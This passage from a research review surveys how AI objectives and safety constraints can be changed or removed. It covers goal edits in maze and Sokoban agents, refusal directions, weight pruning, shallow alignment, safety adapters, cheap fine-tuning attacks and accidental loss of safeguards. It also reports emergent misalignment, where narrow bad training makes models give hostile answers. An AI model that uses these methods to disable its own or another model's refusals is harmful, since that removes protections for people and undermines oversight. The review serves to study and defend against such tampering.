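The accident required nothing beyond the training run that OpenAI had already planned. In the drug-discovery case, the company's score guides every search, so reversing its sign changes the next result. GPT-2's reward model influences it only during training, so someone who reversed the sign afterwards would see no change until they trained GPT-2 again.

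Ziegler and colleagues kept the objective, a reward model, separate from the language model for practical reasons. They tried several times to combine the two in one network, partly to save computation. This failed because they had at most 60,000 human ratings for the reward model and 2 million practice texts for the language model, and couldn't train both well together. Other developers may end up with a separate objective for similar reasons.

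### A goal that a network learned

Many networks have no objective component that a programmer could edit. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one such network, with 3.5 million parameters, which takes an image of a maze as input and outputs a direction to move. In training, it received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in a small region at the top right.

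When the cheese was away from the top-right corner, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. It had learned both habits because both had led to the reward in training. In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, the network reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. It was more likely to reach it when the cheese was close, and three measures of distance predicted the outcome with 82 percent accuracy.

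A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations in all. By inspecting these grids, the researchers found 11 channels in which high values followed the cheese when they moved it.

To find out whether the network used this information, they ran it on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations from another maze. They did this for 200 mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed this move in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent of cases, so the channels also carry some information about other things. The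 40 percent figure may understate the channels' influence, since two positions of the cheese can lead to the same move.

An average over all the open squares in 30 mazes gave weaker evidence. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26 percent when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place in both mazes. One would expect a larger gap if the channels tracked only the cheese, though an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

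Mini and colleagues then tried to direct the network to a square of their choice by raising a single activation in one of the 11 channels, at the matching point on the grid. Without any retraining, the network often went to that square instead of the real cheese. This is close to Wentworth's proposed strategy of finding a goal inside a network and replacing it, but the edit didn't always work, just as the network didn't always go to real cheese.

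They measured their control by the probability of each correct move on the direct route to the chosen square:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

The route has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network makes the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. Taking the $t$-th root makes routes of different lengths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all possible destinations was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

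These figures describe a typical step, not the network's chance of arriving. Small differences per step compound over a long route. If the network had a 0.647 probability of making the right move at each of ten steps, it would complete the route without a wrong move 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. It could still arrive after a detour.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, probably because the network still tended to head for the corner.

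This kind of edit changes where the network goes, but arguably not its goal. The 11 channels represent the position of the cheese, so raising an activation in them is like giving the network false information about where the cheese is. Making the network seek a different kind of object would require changing something else.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened a goal. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from the network's activations as it ran. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the network's probability of turning towards the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined closely, the network behaved as if the cheese were hidden, and it could still move towards the corner. Hiding a hazard from LeCun's agent would disable a penalty in the same way.

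The subtraction had limits too. A difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so one edit could not remove the goal everywhere. Adding the difference didn't make the network seek cheese more often. With a similar edit for the corner, adding strengthened the network's attraction to it, but subtracting didn't weaken it. Changing the sign of these edits had much less predictable effects than changing the sign of a written penalty does.

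### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The maze network can do well by reacting to what it sees, but other agents plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A bad push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning helps. The agent has no separate world model, and its designers didn't program it to search, but the researchers found that it had learned to form and revise plans.

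They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read from the agent's activations at each square the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever would, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs showed a planned route across the board. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

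To test whether these plans controlled the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for a move in the right direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They altered the agent's own path in 200 levels and the path of a box in another 200. For comparison, they made edits of similar strength with patterns from random probes.

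| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied greatly, so their averages are only a rough guide. The trained probes still gave the researchers much better control, especially over the agent's own path.

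These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent still pushed every box onto a target, but by a worse route. Bush and colleagues also had to know which route they wanted and mark the relevant squares in each level, whereas a planner whose objective has been edited works out the new route itself. They also had to repeat the edit to the short route at every step, perhaps because an agent that keeps revising its plan would otherwise have returned to the better one.

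Marking squares as "never" amounts to adding a constraint to the plan. The experiment doesn't test whether someone could remove a learned constraint by erasing these marks. The agent marks a square as "never" when it doesn't expect to go there, either because the square is dangerous or because the agent has no reason to visit it.

### Goals in a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from written instructions, so anyone who controls the instructions can change the goal by rewriting a sentence. It is less clear how the model represents that goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a marked square, one move at a time.

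Both the model's instructions and keys that opened nothing influenced where it went. When the researchers included such a key in a grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 percent of attempts. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the maze network's attraction to the corner, where a habit from training also competed with the current goal.

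The researchers used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network identified the contents of the squares with about 70 percent accuracy. It did best on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39 percent. The neural network usually labelled the goal square correctly but gave the same label to several of its neighbours. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

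After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 percent, and it recovered the goal's position less reliably. A different probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42 to 66 percent. Someone editing the goal would therefore have to consider when to do it as well as where.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice, in preliminary experiments on small grids. They moved the goal or the agent in a copy of the grid to change the best move, then transferred activations between the model's runs on the two versions. Transferring activations at any one of three layers didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. Transferring them at all layers at once could change the move, provided the transfer was at the text of the grid or just before the answer. In 144 control attempts where the best move was the same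 in both versions, the transfer left the move unchanged.

A probe can thus detect a goal in a place where an edit has no effect. The successful edit was also large, because transferring every layer's activations at the description of the grid is much like showing the model a different grid. But the researchers tried only three layers individually, so a more selective edit may exist.

### Written and learned objectives compared

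Written objectives changed completely and learned ones only partly because more of the system's behaviour depended on the edited part when the objective was written. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, since raising one activation out of 32,768 is as small a change as reversing a sign in a program. Every molecule in the company's search went through the same score, and the reversed reward applied throughout GPT-2's training. But the maze network tracked the cheese in several places and also had a second goal, and the language model apparently held the relevant information across many layers. This redundancy gave the learned goals some protection that nobody had designed.

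The comparison isn't entirely fair to written objectives, though, because the people who reversed them worked on their own code, while the researchers who studied learned goals first had to find them. Those researchers also only edited activations. Retraining the maze network with a reward for a different object might replace its goal completely. It would take more compute but perhaps less skill. The researchers partly succeeded with a few small edits and the knowledge they had, and a better method could make learned goals easier to change.

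Only the written cases clearly involved removing a safety constraint. The constraints were the toxicity penalty and the instruction to rate explicit text very low, although the bug in GPT-2's training also reversed the goal of writing cheerfully. The experiments with the maze network and the language model concerned goals, or the systems' information about where those goals were, and the Sokoban edits concerned a plan. None of these experiments tested whether someone could remove a prohibition that a network had learned.

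Partial control may also be enough to defeat a constraint when it isn't enough to redirect a goal. Sending an agent to a particular square requires almost every move to be right, whereas a single forbidden act can violate a constraint. An edit that changed 40 percent of an agent's choices would steer it unreliably but would still seriously breach a rule that is supposed to hold every time. The difficulty of redirecting these learned goals is therefore only weak evidence that a learned constraint, such as a language model's refusal, would be hard to remove.

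## Where safety constraints sit in a language model

Developers can keep a language model's safety constraints in a separate part of the system, where they are easy to find, or train them into the model's weights. Refusal that comes from training is harder to locate, and researchers have spent several years studying where it is in the model and whether it can be removed without damaging the model's other abilities.

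### Constraints that are separate by design

The simplest separate constraint is a filter around the model, usually a second model called a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers can update the classifier to handle new kinds of attack without retraining the main model. But the classifier also has to process the text, and one as large as the main model doubles the computation, so developers often use a smaller, less accurate one. Safety training changes the main model's own weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. But updating the constraint then requires retraining the model, and the training often makes the model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax.

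Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple tried to combine the advantages of both in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025). Their adapters run beside the main model and take its activations as input, in most versions from every layer, without changing them. Because the main model has already done most of the interpretation of the text, an adapter that acts as a classifier can be very small, adding less than 1 percent to the computation.

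Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier gives a random unsafe text a higher risk score than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best adapter scored 0.93 at detecting unsafe answers, while a small separate classifier scored 0.90 and one as large as the main model scored 0.91. The gap was much wider for false statements in summaries, where the adapter and the full-size classifier both scored 0.88 and the small classifier scored 0.61. With two other main models, the full-size classifier scored slightly higher than the adapter. Even a simple linear classifier on the Qwen model's activations scored 0.90 on unsafe answers, so the main model already represented most of the information needed to recognise them.

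An adapter can also change what the system writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token it computes a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The adapter computes its own logits, and the system mixes the two sets:

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda z_{\text{main}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\big]$$

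In the most successful versions, a second adapter classifies each request. If the request seems safe, the system sets $\lambda$ to 1 and uses only the main model's logits. If not, it can set $\lambda$ to 0 and use only the first adapter's logits. The researchers started with a model that had no safety training and compared two such systems with ordinary safety training.

| Version | Conversation (out of 10) | Knowledge test (%) | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) |
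|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Smaller adapter | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Larger adapter | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

The smaller adapter made the model as safe as ordinary training did on one test and safer on the other, while reducing conversational performance by only about a quarter as much. The system still needed less than 2 percent more computation than the main model alone.

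The main model works without the adapter because its weights never changed. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the adapter's term from the formula and leaves the original model, which scores slightly better than the constrained system. Anyone who holds the weights and the code can therefore remove this constraint with almost no effort and keep all of the model's abilities. The same separation between model and constraint lets the owner avoid most of the alignment tax. Krishna and colleagues chose a main model without safety training to isolate the adapter's effect. A developer could instead add an adapter to a model already trained to refuse, so that deleting the adapter would leave the trained refusal in place.

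*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects answers after the main model has written them. One adapter decides which of six kinds of harm an answer contains, and another, trained on that kind, rewrites it. Operators can add or remove correcting adapters to suit local rules and preferences, with minor retraining of the adapter that chooses between them. But someone who controls the software could skip the correction and return the main model's original answer.

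### A small region with a large effect

Ordinary safety training adjusts weights throughout a model without marking which ones matter for refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for these weights in two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and how much to ordinary tasks, then isolated the weights that mattered for refusal but not much for anything else. They did the same for ranks, the simple components that add up to a layer's full table of weights.

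The isolated regions made up about 3 percent of the weights, or about 2.5 percent of the ranks. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 percent. The smaller model's average score on six tests of ordinary ability was 0.58 before the removal and stayed above 0.5 afterward.

Random guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, because three offer two possible answers and three usually offer four. A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 has therefore lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, and it would also fail the 10 percent limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful attack. But one change to the ranks left the score at 0.58, and the model still answered 71 percent of harmful requests in ordinary use. When the researchers combined this change with other attacks, the attack success rate was above 90 percent. The change therefore removed a large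 part of the constraint without any loss of ability that these tests could detect.

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks needed. The model's score fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank reduced it to 0.38. Refusal evidently depends on many of the same parts of the model as ordinary tasks, which makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise that it is harmful. The 3 percent excludes these shared parts, so it covers only the part of the constraint that an attacker can remove with little damage to the model's other abilities.

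Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, found even smaller regions by studying attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Only 3 to 10 heads were important for each concept they examined, including safety. Changing the strength of the safety heads altered about 0.1 percent of the model's weights and raised the attack success rate on a standard test by 72.7 percentage points. For several other concepts, the same heads were important before and after post-training, which fits the view that post-training mostly uses what the model learned in pre-training.

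How researchers choose which attention heads to remove matters a great deal. Wei and colleagues found that over half the heads in the smaller Llama model carried enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 95 percent accuracy. Removing the heads that did this best disabled refusal less effectively than removing the isolated weights. Many parts of the model carry information about harm, but far fewer seem to be responsible for turning it into a refusal.

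### One direction and a few tokens

A model's activations at any point form a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and the activations can contain more or less of it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

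Many weights in many layers may contribute to a direction of this kind, and many later weights may respond to it. Refusal can therefore depend on weights throughout the model but still pass through one shared signal, so that interfering with that signal is enough to stop the model from refusing.

The effect of safety training is also concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base models and found that the KL divergence between them was highest in those tokens and much lower afterward. Over 96 percent of the aligned models' answers to harmful requests began with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

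Qi and colleagues tested the effect of those phrases by making the base models begin their answers with a refusal. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by help. The share of harmful answers from the Llama base model fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma base model, it fell from 85 percent to between 1 and 14 percent. A model can therefore become much safer by learning only to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

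The shortcut can also make aligned models unsafe. When an answer already began with harmful text, their rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent as the opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to training. People who write example answers don't usually start helping with a harmful request and then refuse partway through, so the model has no such examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, almost none of those answers begin harmfully, so training can rarely teach it to recover from a harmful opening.

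Later work suggests that this shallowness comes more from common training methods than from language models themselves. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which three models encountered their safety examples. Training then suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and the difference persisted far into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still represent the harmfulness of an answer deep into writing it. This signal grows stronger as the harmful text gets longer, but it is clear only when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn, and is much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even when its internal representations contain the information needed to stop.

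### Evidence against a clean module

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested. This suggests that refusal is not a module, since one would expect a single direction to account for a module. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing a direction left other components of refusal behind.

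Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that the two correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

These findings suggest that refusal is more complex than a single switch, but not much harder to disable. An attacker only needs to remove enough components to get answers, and can choose from a family of directions that all control refusal.

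Some proposed defences assume that safety has its own subspace, which is a set of directions taken together. A developer could then let customers fine-tune a model while filtering out any change inside that subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption more directly, with tests on five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters.

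The researchers first recorded how safety training had changed each model's weights and identified the directions in which the change was largest. Then they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, keeping only the part of each change that lay in those directions. This preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm than keeping an equal number of random directions did. Any change in those directions seemed to have a large effect on the model. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and filtered those directions out, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

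The changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from safety training. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from safety training and harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped the most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The activations showed no clear division either, and two sets of harmful requests sometimes produced activations that had less in common with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

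Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. This can be consistent with the discovery of a direction that controls refusal, because they compare the largest components of the weights and activations, and such a direction may account for only a small part of the total variation. The two tasks also differ. Disabling refusal only requires finding one small thing that refusal depends on, while filtering out harmful changes requires a developer to find everything that could affect refusal and separate it from everything a customer might legitimately want to change.

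### Freezing the critical weights

Wei and colleagues tested this difference by fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on harmless examples, which is enough to weaken refusal, while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. If those weights held the constraint, freezing them should have preserved it. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
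|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights more than halved the attack success rate for the smallest amount of training. With 100 training examples, it had no effect until the researchers froze about two-thirds of the weights, and even then the effect was very small. Yet removing only 3 percent of the weights had been enough to disable refusal.

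Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass the original safety mechanism. They didn't trace these routes, so this remains a hypothesis, and they ran the experiment on only one model. But the result suggests that the constraint can fail even when the weights that normally produce it stay the same. Those frozen weights still receive input from weights that can change, and their output passes through others that can change too. LeCun's agent has a similar weakness, because retraining its perception module can disable a penalty without changing the penalty itself.

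Because the examples were harmless, the experiment is also relevant to careless operators, who might remove refusal by accident. A developer couldn't prevent this just by locking the weights most responsible for refusal. Training methods that try to make refusal survive fine-tuning therefore have to allow for changes to the model's other weights.

### Small adapters that change conduct broadly

Some fine-tuning has a stranger effect than removing refusal. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, a model sometimes gives hostile or harmful answers to innocent questions on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with undisclosed security flaws. About 20 percent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o then showed the effect, as did about 5 percent of those from an open 32-billion-parameter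 Qwen model, according to Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

The change to the model can be very small. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) produced the effect in the same Qwen model with an adapter on just one of its 64 layers, though the result depended on which layer was used. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter.

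One explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a new specialised skill, so training instead strengthens something the model already has, such as a general tendency to act like a malicious character. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) tested this with adapters of 18 sizes. Cundy predicted that broad misalignment would be most common at intermediate sizes, because the smallest adapters would learn little of anything and the largest could learn the narrow task. The results fit this prediction, but the overall rate of misalignment was only about 2 percent, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the largest sizes.

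Drake and Eberstadt found stronger support in a comparison with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Training an adapter on insecure code made 3.4 percent of a Qwen model's answers misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same code made only 0.3 percent misaligned. This suggests that a smaller change to a model isn't always safer, which matters because adapters are also the cheaper and more common choice. The pattern didn't hold for openly bad medical advice, where full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers more than 20 percent of the time.

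They also looked for a direction behind the effect. Adding a direction taken from a misaligned model to a related model made 2.8 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. But the direction doesn't affect behavior the same way in every case. When they pushed a model away from it during training on bad medical advice, the rate roughly doubled, from about 24 to 50 percent.

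Misalignment may not correspond to a single direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions from models trained on different kinds of bad examples. The directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The paper also found that models were most misaligned on questions the original model represented as similar to the training examples. The change in behavior was therefore broad but uneven, and it depended on the training examples.

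Rao and colleagues are more sceptical that the phenomenon is robust. In their experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further bad training. Much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers, and once they corrected for it, they could misalign the model again. They also noticed that the models' responses to harmful requests stayed largely the same. A small adapter can therefore worsen a model's conduct while leaving most of its refusals intact, so testing only for refusal could miss the change.

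### How closely this resembles a separate objective

Disabling a language model's refusals is much like deleting a penalty from a planner's objective, because most of the model's abilities survive. Recognising harm is also separate from refusing, much as the drug-discovery program could still predict toxicity after its penalty for toxicity became a reward.

Language models resemble planners less closely when it comes to goals. A language model takes most of its immediate goals from written instructions, so an attacker who has disabled refusal has no stored goal to find and replace. Emergent misalignment comes closer to changing the model's own inclinations, but unreliably. Even in GPT-4o, it affected only a reported 20 percent of answers, whereas a new objective in a planner applies to every decision.

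The greatest difference from an agent with a separate objective is that nobody can list the parts of a language model that a defender would have to protect to keep refusal working. The agent's designer can at least list the parts that a penalty depends on. Researchers have found parts of a language model that can be changed to disable refusal, but they haven't found a set of weights that would be enough to preserve it if protected.

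## What it takes to fine-tune safeguards away

An attacker who wants to disable refusal by deleting a direction or a small group of weights must first find that direction or those weights. Fine-tuning doesn't require this search. The attacker supplies examples of the behaviour they want, and training adjusts whichever weights produce it. Many people already fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and an attacker needs few skills beyond theirs. Someone fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can also disable refusal by accident.

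### The first prices

In 2023, Meta's guide to its new Llama 2 models recommended fine-tuning, and OpenAI had just begun to offer it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether these models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They collected 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

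Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful test requests it complied with from 1.8 to 88.8 percent, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3 to 50 percent in five updates to its weights, and 50 examples raised it to 80 percent. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had become more likely to comply with harmful requests in general.

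OpenAI's screening of customers' training data didn't stop these attacks. A stricter filter would have helped, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples in the largest harmful set. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and none of the filters they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on these ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3 percent.

Reported costs for open-weight models were similarly low. *Guardrails Under Test* describes an attack that undid a 70-billion-parameter model's safety training for under $200, using one graphics card, and cut its refusal rate to about 1 percent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites another attack that used about a hundred examples. These costs exclude the researchers' time and apply to models that are now several generations old.

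### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The best recent evidence comes from TAMPERBENCH, which Hossain and colleagues built because earlier researchers had used attacks and measures too different for their results to be compared. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Of their nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tune a model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its activations without changing its weights.

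An attack can fail just because the attacker trained for too long or too briefly, so the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, or about 7,500 in all. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the general-knowledge test score by no more than 10 percent, the toolkit's limit. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

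Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Attackers didn't need a particular method, since each of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced an average score between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had weaker constraints to begin with, scoring 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

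Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After training on a few dozen harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. In a second attack, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89.

Post-training had opposite effects on how harmful the two model families were after tampering. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, while its base model averaged 0.84, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. Post-trained Llama 3 models were usually more harmful than their base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The grader's separate marks for refusal and answer quality help explain the difference. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base models and gave poorer answers. The post-trained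 Llama models refused about as often as their base models but gave better answers, which apparently made them more useful to an attacker. The Qwen result suggests some lasting resistance, but Qwen3-4B's highest score was still 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues also tested five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The most resistant version lowered the highest score by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. The team then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One carefully tuned defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack, in which the training was short and only 2 percent of the data was harmful, but every model with a tuned defence scored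 0.82 or above after a full-strength attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that earlier defences fall short when the attacker can change every weight.

TAMPERBENCH searches for the most harmful result, so these results don't show how few resources an attacker needs to remove safeguards. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) comes closer by measuring harmfulness and ability at intervals during an attack to produce what it calls "cost curves". It compares defended and undefended versions of four models over 84 training runs, and argues that defences that resist an attack at first weaken as the attacker keeps training. Tests that stop early can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

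### The newest open-weight models

The cost of removing safeguards from the most capable open-weight models would be more useful to a policymaker, but developers haven't published it. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed guardrails from large models within days of release, and that someone has demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. When Moonshot published the K3 weights in July 2026, no major developer of open-weight models had disclosed how well its newest release would resist attempts to remove its safeguards.

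The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested Kimi K3 through a hosted service a few days earlier. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), doesn't give a cost for removing the model's safeguards. It found that the safeguards didn't prevent the model from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, so an attacker would have had no effective constraint to remove for the requests in those tests.

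Kimi K3 is too large for most people to fine-tune at home, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But models with their safeguards already removed are available on the same public sites as the originals, and the two that *Guardrails Under Test* included in its trial complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism.

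### Damage that nobody intended

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on widely used collections of harmless examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from about 5 percent to 24 percent with one collection and 32 percent with another. Llama 2's rose from below 1 percent to between 12 and 19 percent. These increases are much smaller than those caused by ten harmful examples, but people fine-tuning on harmless data would have no reason to expect any increase.

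The damage can be far greater. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples. They compared full fine-tuning with adapter training, and measured the attack success rate and the score on a general-knowledge test.

| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 | After 5,000 | Knowledge before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
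|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6% | 75% | 71% | 69% | 55% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6% | 2% | 45% | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7% | 64% | 58% | 74% | 70% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7% | 5% | 9% | 74% | 74% | 72% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the Llama model's knowledge score by a fifth, which would exceed TAMPERBENCH's 10 percent limit. An operator who did this by accident might notice a loss that large and start again. The Qwen model's score fell by only 6 percent, and its operator could easily deploy it without realising that it now answered most harmful requests.

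Adapters were much safer than full fine-tuning with 100 examples, although the Llama adapter's advantage shrank as the training data grew. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, however, training on insecure code with an adapter made a model's conduct worse than full fine-tuning did. An operator therefore can't assume that the method that best preserves refusal also best preserves the rest of a model's conduct.

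TAMPERBENCH gives a third estimate, an average of 0.35 out of 1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. But Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings, so this result is closer to a severe accidental loss of safeguards than to a typical one.

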